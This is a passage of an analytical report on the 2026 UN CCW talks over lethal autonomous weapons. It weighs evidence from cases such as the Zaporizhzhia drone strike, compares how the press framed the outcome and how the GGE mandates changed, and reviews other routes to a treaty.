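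Protocol V is a limited precedent, though. The 2002 mandate did include the word "negotiate". The protocol mainly covers clean-up after fighting, and it qualifies many of its duties with phrases such as "where feasible". No army had to give up a weapon it valued. Several parties are spending heavily on the autonomous weapons that new rules would restrict, and they can object at every stage.

The CCW can evidently produce binding law when the main military powers do not object. Campaigners who say it cannot deliver are in effect predicting that Russia, the United States and a few others will not change their position by 2028. This prediction is reasonable, since more than two years of work on the rolling text did not persuade either country to support a treaty, but a change of government could prove it wrong. Rauf, who called the outcome a missed opportunity, told Deen that the states most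 committed to binding rules were increasingly prepared to leave the CCW if it stayed blocked, and that much would depend on what the GGE produced in 2027 and 2028.

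## Are the weapons the campaigners warn of already in use?

Some of these weapons are already in use, but few cases are public and the evidence for most is weak. Ukrainian investigators have fairly good evidence that a Russian drone picked its own aim point during an attack on a petrol station in July 2026. A Ukrainian manufacturer says its drones killed soldiers without supervision in 2024. In most other cases that campaigners and reporters cite, a pilot had already chosen the target or software was advising officers.

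The answer also depends on how broadly one defines an autonomous weapon. According to UN News (2025), nobody was using autonomous weapons in conflicts when the Geneva talks began in 2014. But Israel had been selling the Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives at any enemy radar it detects, since the 1990s. Gubrud (2015) pointed out that US policy could class a missile as "semi-autonomous" even if it searched for its own target after launch. Both the Harpy and such a missile would probably count as autonomous weapons under the GGE's broad description. Cheap drones that search by camera for everyday objects or people are a newer development.

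### Drones that steer themselves at the end

Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times that Russia and Ukraine had already used AI in several drone models for the "last mile", the final stage of an attack after a remote pilot has selected the target (*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). This is the only task for which armies have used machine vision on a large scale, according to *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's report by Meduza, an independent Russian news site.

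Such drones are not autonomous weapons if their software can only follow a target that a person has marked. But armies have strong reasons to use drones that find their own targets. Kramer notes that drone pilots have become prime targets, and these drones don't need a pilot.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets (a 19-year-old student), Oleksii Svirin (41) and Roman Karpii (48). The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names all three. Kramer's account relies on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

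The investigators say people programmed the drone to fly to that station. On the way, it compared the view from its camera with stored images of the terrain. Near the station, its software looked for an object it had learned to recognise, most likely a propane tank, and chose where to strike. The drone belonged to a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals. The investigators found small Nvidia computers on the drones but no antennas. Because the data were not encrypted, they could read which kinds of object the software was meant to attack.

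This is more detail than outsiders usually get, but most of it comes from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed the New York Times two other drones, which had failed to explode, and its reporters photographed the computers inside. Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the computers were its Jetson Orin model, but could not confirm what they had been doing. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, said the attack "would be" the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

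Others were less cautious than she was. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, calls the attack one of the first "confirmed cases" of its kind. It also wrongly says that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". People selected the station, and the drone missed it.

Reports also give different dates for the strike. Semblen notes that Common Dreams puts it in July and France 24 in September. September cannot be right, because the New York Times published its investigation on 24 August. Drones hit petrol stations in the city more than once, which may explain the confusion. Regionews.UA's *Російська атака на Запоріжжя* (2026) reports damage to another station on 23 June.

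People chose the petrol station and the software chose which propane tank to hit there, so whether the drone chose its target depends on which of these counts as the target. The GGE chair's September understanding doesn't quite settle this, because the planners had picked a specific place but only a class of object within it. But the chair also said that a system's capability counts. A drone that can search for any propane tank can choose one, so on that basis it was an autonomous weapon.

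"Meaningful human control" is even harder to apply here. The people who launched the drone knew the place and roughly the time of the attack, but they could not control its effects. According to an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), much of the diplomatic deadlock comes from states' insistence on using this phrase to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. This case partly supports that criticism, since people who accept the standard could still disagree about whether the drone met it.

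The three people died when the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The software had not mistaken them for a target. A drone flying to preset coordinates might have hit the same building, while a pilot watching live video might have steered around it. The attack is therefore better evidence of the danger of flying without a pilot than of the danger of letting software select targets.

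The software may have been poorly prepared for a city. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, told Kramer that it was "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Schwarz and Dorsey write in Asia Times that training data from armed conflict are hard to get and almost never cover the variety of real situations. Simulation is an obvious substitute, but a drone trained that way may still meet buildings and streets unlike those it trained on.

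### Drones told to destroy everything

An older case fits the campaigners' warnings better. In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a 2024 test in which ten quadcopters flew to the front near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut. Their operators had switched them to what he called "Terminator mode". The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) describes the drones as set to destroy anything in a given area.

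If Kokhanovskyy is right, the drones selected their own targets within an area and time set by people, which clearly meets the definition of an autonomous weapons system. Their targets included people, whereas the Zaporizhzhia drone was apparently searching for a tank.

The evidence is much weaker, though. Tom's Hardware reports that piloted drones inspected the area afterwards and that the victims were thought to be "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Images taken after an attack near a front line under regular fire may not show which weapon killed someone. Kokhanovskyy also makes drones for a living and was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

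Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) said in June that the manufacturer had "confirmed" the killings, though it added "if true" further down. Two months later, the journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still used "if confirmed". "If confirmed" is the better wording because Kokhanovskyy was the source of the claim and could hardly confirm it himself.

Ukraine has continued testing. Mykhailo Fedorov, its defence minister until recently, said its forces were trying out drones in Crimea that select targets on their own. According to Meduza, nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

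Armed ground robots play a smaller part in the war, though they look more like the "killer robots" of the headlines. In August the Associated Press reported that Ukraine mostly used ground vehicles to carry supplies and evacuate people, and that its efforts to arm more of them were still limited.

### Software that suggests targets in Gaza and Iran

The best-known reports from Gaza concern an Israeli program called Lavender. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, mostly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

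Even by the officers' account, Lavender was a decision-support system, because an officer approved each name and air crews carried out the attacks. But the 20 seconds spent on each approval are a good reason to doubt that it meant much.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March 2026 that American forces were using AI tools to sift through large amounts of data in the war with Iran. He added that humans would always make the final decisions on what to strike. This is an official's assurance, and outsiders can't check how carefully people made those decisions, but the tools Cooper described were also decision-support systems.

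### Why outsiders can rarely tell

An attack looks much the same from the ground whether a pilot or software picked the target. The drone is often the same too, because one model can run in several modes. Kokhanovskyy's quadcopters came into use as autonomous weapons when someone switched their mode.

In an article on a new AI-equipped version of the Shahed-136 attack drone, the Ukrainian news site UNITED24 Media quotes a commentator who says machine vision based on Nvidia's Jetson Orin computer guides the drone onto its target at the end of the flight. Ukrainian intelligence also found a Jetson Orin in a Russian cruise missile in August, but the hardware alone doesn't show that the missile could choose targets.

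The missing antennas in Zaporizhzhia are better evidence. Some piloted drones send no radio signals because a fibre-optic cable connects them to the operator, so radio silence does not prove that a drone had no pilot. If a drone has neither a cable nor an antenna, nobody was flying it by remote control at the end. It might still have been heading for preset coordinates, or for a particular object whose picture someone had loaded before launch. Investigators have to read the software to rule that out, and even the software shows only what the drone could do. To establish what it did on that flight, they would need a flight record, which the explosion may destroy.

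Russia could also make the next inspection much harder by encrypting the data.

An operator's presence doesn't prove that a person approved a strike either. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, describes an imaginary drone that requests permission to hit a vehicle before it reaches a residential area. The operator is still deciding when the drone attacks with one second left, killing six noncombatants. Investigators who found a working radio link and an operator on duty could easily conclude that a person had approved the strike.

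UN investigators could not determine whether autonomous weapons had been used in Libya. In 2021 a panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo there reported that forces allied with the government had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones, among other weapons, against retreating fighters. The panel wrote that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. But it did not establish that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while operating without that link, and the manufacturer said an operator had to select the target.

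The people who know most about whether these weapons have been used also have reasons to misrepresent it. An army may want to hide an autonomous attack or blame its enemy for one, and a manufacturer may want to advertise its product. The Associated Press reported in August that the UN and the ICRC had not confirmed battlefield use, but this does not mean that they had investigated and found none.

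### Would the rules discussed in Geneva have applied?

The rules in the GGE's December 2025 draft would probably have covered the petrol station attack. The draft called for a way to switch a weapon off in time. The Molniya had no antenna, so nobody could have recalled it after launch, and it could have complied only if it had some automatic way of ending the attack. Limits on target types might also have ruled out propane tanks, depending on what negotiators wrote.

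A ban on targeting people would not have covered this attack, since the software was apparently looking for an object. But attacking a petrol station that serves only civilians is already illegal, whether a pilot or software selects the target. Kramer reports that, according to local air-defence officials, Russia had been aiming its test drones at pumps and propane tanks as well as military recruitment centres. Whoever chose civilian petrol stations as targets was probably breaking existing law, so a new treaty would have helped only if Russia had joined and obeyed it.

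The 2024 test is a clearer case for new law. If the commander knew that only enemy soldiers were in the area, existing law may have allowed the attack, and the GGE's draft might have too if the results were predictable enough. The ban on targeting people that the ICRC and the campaigners want would have prohibited it.

Neither set of rules would have covered Lavender or the American tools in Iran, because people approved the targets. Campaigners can cite them to show how little human approval may mean in practice, but states would need separate rules on how officers use advice from software in order to regulate them.

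Drones that only follow a marked target would also have been exempt. That exemption could be hard to maintain if a software update let the same drone choose targets. The chair's test of capability would help, because investigators who capture a drone intact may be able to show what its software can do, even if they cannot show which mode its operator used.

### How far does the evidence support the campaigners' urgency?

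Türk's statement in June that "this reality is now upon us" was right if he meant that armies had begun to use such weapons. Tegmark's "slaughterbots are already here" goes too far, because the drone in the best-documented case was searching for a propane tank rather than a person. On 25 August, the day after the New York Times published its investigation, Guterres and Spoljaric wrote more cautiously that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target humans. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, someone had already let machines do so.

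The Associated Press reported in November that, according to activists, armies had deployed such drones only in "select instances". This may understate their use in some places. On 3 July, three days before the strike, Костенко (2026), in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*, reported that a Ukrainian specialist known as Flash saw Russia using autonomous Molniyas on a large scale around Zaporizhzhia. Both reports can be right, since an army can use a weapon heavily around one city and rarely elsewhere.

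The known death toll is three civilians and perhaps two soldiers, in a war in which Russian air attacks have killed thousands of Ukrainian civilians. This evidence would not support a claim by campaigners that delay is already causing many deaths.

The evidence supports the campaigners on how quickly the weapons could spread. Nvidia's Jetson Orin computer costs a few hundred dollars, and the company says it cannot track modules resellers pass on. The one found in a Russian cruise missile dated from March 2025, long after Western governments had restricted such exports to Russia. Armies can therefore get the computer easily, although they still need to write and test the software.

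National restraint may not last either. Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage, according to Small Wars Journal, but the country's tests in Crimea suggest the prohibition has exceptions. Kokhanovskyy wants the rules changed and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that need a person only for the last step.

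## Did the talks fail, as some of the press said?

The talks failed to start the treaty negotiations that most governments had wanted. They didn't collapse, though, because the parties adopted a decision that gives the GGE its most demanding mandate so far. Newspapers and officials described this result as anything from a "dead end" to a "significant step forward". They mostly agreed on the facts but judged them by different standards.

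### One decision under many headlines

Much of the coverage goes back to two news agency reports. In one, Jamey Keaten of the Associated Press wrote that efforts to set firm rules "ran aground" and called the outcome "the latest failure to set guardrails for AI". ABC News ran his report under a headline about "more talks but no firm commitment", and the Utah broadcaster KSL ran it under a very similar one, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, so both articles reflect the same journalist's judgement. Keaten also connects the outcome to warnings about AI systems "going rogue", but most of the concerns in Geneva were different and could apply even to a drone that did exactly what its commander wanted.

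Emma Farge's report for Reuters spread in the same way, but one headline changed its meaning. The Jerusalem Post wrote in its headline that Israel, Russia and the United States "oppose UN members talks" on regulating killer robots. According to the story itself, the three opposed binding rules. They let the decision on further talks pass. The Italian weekly Internazionale carried a slightly later version of the report, with the plainer headline that states had agreed to talks.

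"Collapse", from Bot Mutiny's headline on its summary of the Guardian's report, is the least accurate description, since the talks ended with an agreement. "Dead end", the Inter Press Service headline on Deen's article, doesn't fit the article very well, because its main expert, Tariq Rauf, does not rule out meaningful results from the GGE in 2027 and 2028.

Stanciuc's headline says that the UN "puts off" rules, which is fair, since the parties postponed the question of legal force until 2028. But another title for the same page says the talks "fail to agree rules", and NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that they "failed to deliver binding rules". No conference could have delivered binding rules in a week, and even the seven countries with the most ambitious plan asked only for a mandate to draft a protocol during 2027. The parties failed at the earlier step of deciding whether to begin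 drafting.

NPR makes the decision sound newer than it was by writing that diplomats agreed "to start discussing options", which they had been doing since 2014. It also writes that weapons able to make life-and-death decisions "will remain unregulated" for at least two years. The law of armed conflict already regulates these weapons, though there will be no treaty specifically for them in that time.

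Swissinfo, the international service of Swiss public broadcasting, reported "only a minimal consensus". Ziegler, a law professor at Lausanne, reproduced the start of its report on a blog for students. Swissinfo's phrase is probably the best short description, because it conveys both that states agreed and how little they agreed on. The ICRC was also precise, referring in the title of its statement to a "failure to launch negotiations", which makes clear what had failed.

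### Two verdicts in Internazionale

Internazionale also published two longer pieces on the outcome. The harsher one is *Non vietare le armi autonome è un fallimento per l'umanità* ("Not banning autonomous weapons is a failure for humanity"; Haski, 2026). Pierre Haski wrote it as a column for the French radio station France Inter, and Andrea Sparacino translated it into Italian, so the two versions count as one French columnist's opinion.

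Haski argues that if the world were a democracy, it would have banned killer robots. Instead, the United States, Russia and Israel stopped more than a hundred other countries from doing so. Haski sees this as a sign that force is returning to international relations at the expense of law, and cites the number of states on each side, the use of AI in the wars those three countries are fighting, and the history of arms control. That history includes successes against chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines, and a setback in the return of cluster munitions in Ukraine.

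The column is right that most of the states at the conference lost, but they had not come to vote on a total ban. Most supported a proposal to negotiate a protocol that would probably have banned some autonomous weapons and regulated the rest. According to the EU diplomats who spoke to Politico, more than three governments resisted. Even if the majority had won every vote, its treaty would have bound only the states that joined it.

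Cluster munitions are a better example of that limit than of Haski's point. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has joined the treaty that bans them, so neither broke it by using them.

Haski also argues that China is as reluctant to accept limits as the other three, but wants to look like a leader of the global south and can leave the vetoes to Russia and the United States. This fits China's abstention in October and its apparent openness to a protocol in November. However, a sincere but cautious government might have acted the same way, and nobody can tell which explanation is right while other states object first.

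The translation seems to have introduced at least one mistake. Haski cites Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, in which the head of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, says the United States would need certain weapons if its adversaries had them. The Italian text describes them as "atomic" weapons, which the United States has had since 1945, so the word should almost certainly be "autonomous".

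The other piece, *Le armi autonome e il limite della diplomazia* (Belhadj Mohamed, 2026), is original reporting published the next day. It draws on the states' speeches, the September report and a conversation with an Italian diplomat during the conference. The diplomat said not to expect a quick conclusion, because diplomacy takes a long time. At the time, the delegates were still struggling to approve their rules of procedure.

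Belhadj Mohamed blames the consensus rule as well as the military powers, but acknowledges that the rule keeps those powers in the talks. The article also gives the opponents' reasons, which Haski leaves out. The United States feared that new binding rules would fragment the law of armed conflict and thought voluntary principles would be easier for states to adopt. Russia did not want the conference to settle in advance whether new rules would be binding. Israel disputed that a protocol was urgent. China favoured a binding instrument but wanted more time than the seven countries had proposed.

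The American worry about fragmentation is reasonable, since a protocol would bind only the states that joined it. But the law of armed conflict is already uneven in this way, partly because the United States has not joined Additional Protocol I.

Italy wanted a protocol and insisted that the conference produce results the public could understand. The decision did badly by that test, because even journalists who followed the talks could not agree on whether states had started, extended or ended a process.

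Belhadj Mohamed also examines the September report, which the GGE will use as its starting point. The report allows people to control a weapon indirectly, through measures taken before its use, and calls for a way to deactivate it only as far as this is possible or feasible. An army could therefore send out a drone with no radio link to search for trucks, then argue that its planning and testing amounted to human control and that recalling the drone wasn't feasible. If the GGE keeps this wording, even a binding instrument might permit much of what campaigners want to stop.

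In a related complaint, Privacy International's advocacy coordinator, Tomaso Falchetta, told the conference that companies had made money from the personal data of billions of people and that the same business model now helped to decide "who lives and who dies". Belhadj Mohamed observes that the September report recognises risks such as biased data but does not turn them into specific duties that anyone could check.

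### Why officials called it progress

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, hailed a "significant achievement". According to the Associated Press report on KSL, she also acknowledged that the glass was "half full or half empty", because Guterres had hoped for a legally binding deal in 2026. The second remark was more candid, since Nakamitsu works for Guterres and was admitting that the conference had not delivered what he asked for.

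Nakamitsu then urged countries to start work as early as Monday on the strongest possible instrument "to prohibit and regulate" the weapons. She was describing the instrument she would like, but the decision itself is weaker, because negotiators had just dropped "prohibitions and restrictions" from the text.

The Swiss foreign ministry was more positive. In a press release, it welcomed states' agreement to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the use of autonomous weapons as "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament", the effort to limit weapons because of the harm they do to people. The ministry did not mention in the release's opening paragraph that the instrument may be voluntary.

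That paragraph mentions that a Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, chaired the talks. The ministry was therefore assessing a conference led by its own diplomat, and few governments would announce that such a conference had failed. Thöni and the ministry should count as one favourable voice, much as Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots count as one critical campaign.

Switzerland also had reason to welcome a decision that kept the GGE at work. In a submission to the UN, Switzerland (2024) called the GGE "uniquely placed" to develop international measures on these weapons, because of its membership and more than ten years of expertise. But in the same submission, Switzerland asked for "progressive development" of the law, meaning new rules as well as a restatement of old ones. The November decision it welcomed falls short of that, because it only has the GGE consider whether new rules are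 needed.

The ministry's phrase, "a significant step forward", spread through the Swiss press. Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026) quoted it in the headline as the ministry's judgement. Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre sur les robots* (2026), a report from the Swiss news agency ATS, went further and said in its own words that 128 states were laying the foundations of a framework, though it added that a binding agreement was still out of reach. The 128 states are the treaty's full membership, so the headline makes the support sound more active than it was.

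In a more modest defence, tired negotiators told NPR that the agreement was better than nothing and showed that the UN's disarmament process could still function. Anyone who wants the CCW to deal with autonomous weapons would find the first claim hard to dispute.

In September, Swissinfo noted that several countries were leaving the treaty against anti-personnel mines. It suggested that opening negotiations on autonomous weapons would show that states could still agree to limit weapons despite their conflicts. In November, states agreed to write a text, which is a weaker sign of this. The conference also never adopted its agenda. Still, neither Russia nor Ukraine, which are both parties to the CCW and at war with each other, blocked the decision.

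### How the mandate compares with those of 2021 and 2023

The officials' case depends largely on whether the new mandate improves on the earlier ones. The 2021 wording below comes from Stop Killer Robots, which quoted it to criticize it, and the verbs of the 2023 mandate appear in Switzerland's submission.

| Mandate | Task of the GGE | Deadline | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | One more year, with ten days of meetings | Existing protocols as an example, along with "other options" |
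| 2023 | "consider and formulate" a "set of elements of an instrument" | The 2026 Review Conference | "without prejudging its nature" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Report in 2028 | GGE recommends, parties decide; a binding protocol is one possibility |

The main change is in what the GGE has to produce. "Possible measures" could mean almost anything, including an exchange of advice on how to test weapons. "Elements of an instrument" are the parts from which someone might later write a document, and "an instrument" is the document itself. An instrument need not be binding, since a political declaration is one too. But the group will not have done its job if it returns in 2028 with only a list of topics, which would have been enough in 2022.

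The verb matters less than the coverage suggests, since "elaborate" was already in the much vaguer 2021 mandate.

The 2021 mandate gave nobody the task of choosing a legal form, and the 2023 mandate required the GGE not to prejudge the choice. The new mandate requires a recommendation. Governments that want voluntary guidelines will have to argue for them in the GGE, where other governments can ask for their reasons. This makes the question harder to avoid, but governments can still reject binding rules as easily as before.

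In 2021, Stop Killer Robots called that year's mandate "ambiguous" and "a disgraceful representation of all of the hard work" states had done. It complained that delegates had spent the week removing substance from the text and that states would keep meeting "without agreeing to work towards a specific goal". Its press release appears in *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails but hope emerges*, published by the United Nations Association in Britain (UNA-UK). UNA-UK was a member of the campaign, so the assessment came from within it.

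The coalition had made nearly the same complaint in 2018, when Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Handful of Countries* reported that talks would continue "with no clear objective" and with even less time for decisions. In 2026 that objection no longer applied, because the GGE had a document to write and a date for finishing it. The coalition now objected that the mandate was too weak. This change in its complaints is evidence that the mandates had improved, and it is better evidence than officials' praise because the coalition had no reason to make the CCW look good.

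The 2021 critics' predictions were less accurate. Ben Donaldson of UNA-UK said the CCW had "nothing to show" for eight years of discussion and expected the majority to start work on a new treaty in 2022. Instead, the majority stayed in the GGE, which adopted the September 2026 report.

It doesn't follow from the table that the next step, in 2028, will be a treaty. The GGE completed its 2023 task partly by removing what some members would not accept, and it may well produce an instrument with little in it the same way. Each earlier step also left the opponents free to refuse binding rules later. Accepting such rules would be the first step that requires them to give something up, so their willingness to take the earlier ones is weak evidence that they will take it. The mandate is also still weaker than the 2002 mandate that led to Protocol V.

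### By which standards did the talks fail?

The talks failed by the campaigners' standard. Stop Killer Robots said in its *Advocacy briefing* (2026) that states "must mandate negotiations on a legal instrument", and states did not do so. The result looks slightly better by a looser standard. In September, Human Rights Watch wrote that the GGE's watered-down report had "left the door open for more concrete action in November". An order to write a document is a little more concrete than the elements the GGE already had.

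The conference also missed Guterres's 2026 deadline for a treaty. It was already too late to meet that deadline when the conference began, so it is fair to blame the conference only for not launching negotiations. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his successor will have to decide whether to set another date.

Many critics judged the talks by whether the result reflected what most states wanted, and it clearly did not. According to Løvold, Pakistan told delegates on the second day of the conference that they faced a decision that "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". Løvold concludes that the CCW gave its answer on Saturday. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told him that the outcome "calls into question the viability of the current negotiating framework".

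Growing support has not changed this. Stop Killer Robots counted 68 states calling for a legal instrument in 2021 and 98 at the November conference. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, but a rise that large is probably real. Those states could have started negotiations under majority rule, but under consensus a single opponent could still block them. This is a serious criticism of the CCW, but every party knew the rule when it joined. The criticism is more useful for deciding where campaigners should seek a treaty than for judging how well delegates did that week.

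The conference almost completely failed to review the treaty, which even governments that liked its decision on autonomous weapons could hardly deny. Rauf told Deen that holding the whole week informally had deprived the conference "of its mandate to review the Convention".

The talks did not fail when compared with what the GGE had received before, or with no decision at all. The decision sets a task, a starting point and a date, so Max Tegmark went too far in calling it "an empty agreement".

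The talks look less successful when compared with the pace of the technology. In December 2021, Clare Conboy, a spokesperson for Stop Killer Robots, told Fortune (2021) that technology was "really beginning to outpace the rate of diplomatic talks". Brazil's ambassador made a similar complaint in November 2026. Over those five years, the GGE's task changed from "possible measures" to "an instrument", while the public evidence of autonomous attacks went from a disputed report about a Turkish drone in Libya to wreckage in Zaporizhzhia with readable software on board. The technology is also cheap enough to spread beyond armies. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can buy or build some autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons.

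By this standard the diplomats are falling behind even though their mandates keep improving, and a more productive week in Geneva would only have narrowed the gap.

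## Could a treaty be negotiated somewhere else?

In December 2021, as Amnesty International's *Geneva* reported, Verity Coyle called on "committed states" to lead "an external process" like those that produced the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Governments could still do this. They can ask the UN General Assembly to convene a treaty conference or organise one themselves. Either way, they can adopt a treaty over the objections of Russia or the United States, but it would bind only the states that joined it, and those two would almost certainly stay out. Campaigners who have given up on the CCW therefore have to show that a treaty without those two countries would be worth having.

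Coyle had some reason for hope in 2021. Austria's foreign minister and New Zealand's disarmament minister had both called for new law, and new governing coalitions in Norway and Germany had promised action. Steve Goose, Human Rights Watch's arms director, predicted in its *killer robots military powers stymie ban* (2021) that public revulsion would "ultimately drive forward an international treaty". Several governments held conferences outside the CCW, including one in Costa Rica in 2023 and one in Vienna in 2024 that more than 140 states attended, but none of these governments used the meetings to start negotiations.

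### What campaigners have asked for since November

Max Tegmark made the clearest call to leave the talks. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), published the day the conference closed, he urged frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". He probably meant the General Assembly, though he didn't name it. Løvold wrote the same day that states serious about protecting people would have to pursue rules elsewhere.

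Coyle, now at Human Rights Watch, called the new mandate disappointing but did not repeat the 2021 call in the quoted reaction. Bonnie Docherty, also of Human Rights Watch, indirectly came closer to making that call. According to Bot Mutiny, she worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Governments negotiated both outside the CCW, so her experience of fast negotiations comes from other forums.

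Stop Killer Robots has not committed to one forum. In its August briefing, it said that starting negotiations mattered more than where they were held, and nine months earlier it had given a practical reason to doubt the CCW. Its *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025) reported that the parties struggled to find a country willing to chair their annual meeting in November 2025, which shrank to half an hour of administrative decisions. But the coalition also called the CCW an important part of international law and said states must resist attempts to erode it. If the states that care most about the CCW move their main project elsewhere, they may weaken it further.

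By early December no government appeared to have publicly proposed a conference by any route. Governments that supported negotiations in September did not necessarily support holding them outside the CCW. In the statement that Brazil first read out in 2025, quoted by Automated Decision Research, 42 countries said they were ready to move towards negotiations "within the CCW".

### A majority vote inside the CCW

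States could also try to get around the consensus rule without leaving the treaty. Under Article 8, according to Stop Killer Robots, one or more states can send a written proposal for a protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who asks all the parties for their views. If at least 65 of the 128 parties agree, the Secretary-General convenes a negotiating conference open to all states, including those outside the treaty.

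The campaign's count of 98 supporters in November suggests that this majority exists, although a government might hesitate to put in writing what it said in a speech. The greater difficulty would be finishing the negotiations. Under Article 8, the conference adopts a protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", which governments adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia could argue that a new protocol needs consensus too, so the majority could negotiate for a year and then have one state claim the right to block the result.

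### Through the General Assembly

The General Assembly normally takes up disarmament in its First Committee each October. A group of states would propose a resolution there to convene a conference to negotiate a binding treaty and set its dates. The committee would vote on the resolution, and then the full Assembly would vote, usually in December. A two-thirds majority of those voting would be more than enough in both votes. Delegates would then negotiate, adopt a text and open it for signature, and the treaty would take effect once an agreed number of states had ratified it.

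The sponsors would have to be careful about the conference's voting rules, as the Arms Trade Treaty shows. In 2009 the Assembly called a conference to negotiate rules on arms exports but told it to work by consensus. The conference failed in 2012, and Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a second attempt in March 2013. Supporters took the finished text back to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to three. The adopted text still contained concessions that negotiators had made to try to reach consensus.

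For the treaty banning nuclear weapons, the Assembly instead agreed in December 2016 to call a conference that could vote, and 122 states adopted the treaty the following July. None of the nuclear-armed states attended, and none has joined the treaty since.

The Assembly would also give an equal vote to the roughly one-third of UN members outside the CCW. One of them is Egypt, which signed the convention but never ratified it. On the last day in Geneva, its delegation shouted at the conference chair over the exclusion of non-members, according to the Guardian report summarised by Bot Mutiny.

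According to Stop Killer Robots' *Latest news* (2026), the committee has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons four years in a row, and 163 states supported the latest one. Fewer would probably vote to convene a conference that the United States and Russia oppose, but the sponsors could lose 50 of those votes and still win easily.

### Through a conference of willing states

Governments can negotiate a treaty entirely outside the UN. One government or a small core group invites others to a conference and asks them to endorse a declaration that commits them to conclude a treaty by a certain date, which discourages states that only want to obstruct. The core group then drafts a text, hosts several rounds of talks and calls a final conference at which delegates can vote if necessary. Although the hosts have to organise and largely pay for the meetings, and opponents can dismiss the result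 as the work of a self-selected club, the group can start whenever it likes.

Both of Coyle's examples took this route after the CCW had disappointed the states that wanted a ban.

In May 1996 a CCW Review Conference required anti-personnel mines to be detectable and extended the rules on landmines to civil wars, but it still allowed armies to use the mines. That October Canada hosted a meeting in Ottawa, where its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised delegates by inviting them back to sign a ban before the end of 1997. Austria wrote the first draft. At the final conference in Oslo, the United States asked for an exemption for the Korean peninsula, among other changes. The other delegations refused, and the United States declined to join. Delegates adopted the treaty in September 1997, and 122 states signed it in December.

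The cluster munitions case is closer to the present one. In November 2006, another Review Conference rejected a call to negotiate on cluster munitions and agreed only to further expert discussions. Norway announced its own process the same day, and 46 states endorsed its plan in Oslo three months later. A core group that included Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand did much to bring about the treaty, which 107 states adopted in Dublin in May 2008. Those four countries were among the seven that asked for a one-year negotiation in November 2026, as was Brazil, which has made cluster munitions and never joined the treaty against them.

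| Treaty | Route | From launch to adoption | Major states outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines | Willing states | October 1996 to September 1997 | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, South Korea |
| Cluster munitions | Willing states | February 2007 to May 2008 | The same six, plus Turkey and Brazil |
| Arms trade | General Assembly | December 2009 to April 2013 | United States, Russia, India |
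| Nuclear weapons | General Assembly | December 2016 to July 2017 | All nuclear-armed states |

China joined the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020, seven years after abstaining in the vote to adopt it. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it, then announced in 2019 that it would not ratify it. A government's position during negotiations is therefore an imperfect guide to what it does later.

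### What the two treaties did to states that stayed out

Opponents of a treaty negotiated outside the CCW argue that it would bind mostly states that do not build the weapons. If Ireland and Panama gave up drones that hunt for soldiers, nobody at the front in Ukraine would be any safer. Russia and the United States at least take part in the CCW talks.

This is partly wrong about who joined the earlier treaties. Britain, France and Germany had all stockpiled cluster munitions. Britain went to the Dublin conference hoping to keep two types, but its prime minister, Gordon Brown, gave them up during the talks. Of the governments that reportedly resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons this November, Britain, France, Germany and Japan have joined both the landmine and cluster munition treaties, and Turkey has joined the landmine treaty. A government that resists a treaty in a consensus forum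 may still join once the treaty exists and its allies have signed.

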